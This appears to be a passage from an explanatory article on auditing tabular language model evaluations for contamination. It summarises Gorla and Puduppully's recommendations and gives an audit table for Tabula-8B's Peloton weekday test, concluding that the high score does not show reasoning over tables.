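Gorla and Puduppully make seven recommendations for evaluating tabular language models. On contamination, they ask evaluators to describe their method, state what share of the training corpus they searched, and report approximate matches and matches on entities such as names, in addition to matches on rows. On reasoning, they ask evaluators to check that a model cannot solve the task just by understanding the text, in addition to doing the association search.

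They also recommend publishing the evaluation code and the raw predictions, which are particularly useful for studying task leakage. If Tabula-8B's answer to every Peloton question were public, anyone could compare its accuracy on common and rare dates without running the model. The recommendations do not include counting wrong answers as a control or estimating how often the fact appeared in the training data, so an audit record should include both.

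The record below covers the Peloton test. The searches and model scores come from Gorla and Puduppully, and the exposure estimate comes from training details that Tabula-8B's developers published. "Not done" means no published result exists.

| Item | Finding | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Training on tables taught Tabula-8B to reason over tables | Chosen for this audit |
| Score | 99.4%, against a majority-class baseline of 21.2% | Done |
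| Deciding column | Workout_Date, which fixes the weekday in any dataset | Done |
| Search for copies | No exact match in T4 for workout identifiers, timestamps or instructors | Partly done, since the search did not cover all of T4 |
| Search terms for the association | "2021-11-30" and "Tuesday" in the same record | Partly done, with one date in one format |
| Matches | 844 records in 24 parts of T4, of which 637 are power-grid records | Done for that date, but without a count of separate tables |
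| Wrong-answer control | Counts for the same date with the other six weekdays | Not done |
| Exposure estimate | T4 taught this date's weekday about 3 to 20 times on average, but quite possibly never | Rough calculation that assumes three possible target columns per table |
| Recall tests | The date alone, rare dates, dates 400 years later, an invented calendar | Not done |
| Control models | Llama 3-8B 0.6%, Alpaca 21.2%, Alpaca+Q 94.2%, none of them trained on T4 | Done |
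| Inflation | At most about 78 points from knowing the dates from any source, and about 5 points from T4 | Estimated from the baseline and control models |
| Verdict | The score does not support the claim, because one column settles the answer and a model without T4 came within about 5 points. Recall is likely but unproven. The score does support using the model to fill in weekdays for similar dates. | Provisional |
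| Not checked | All other dates in the test, the test's own date format, Llama 3-8B's original training data, and accuracy by date | Open |
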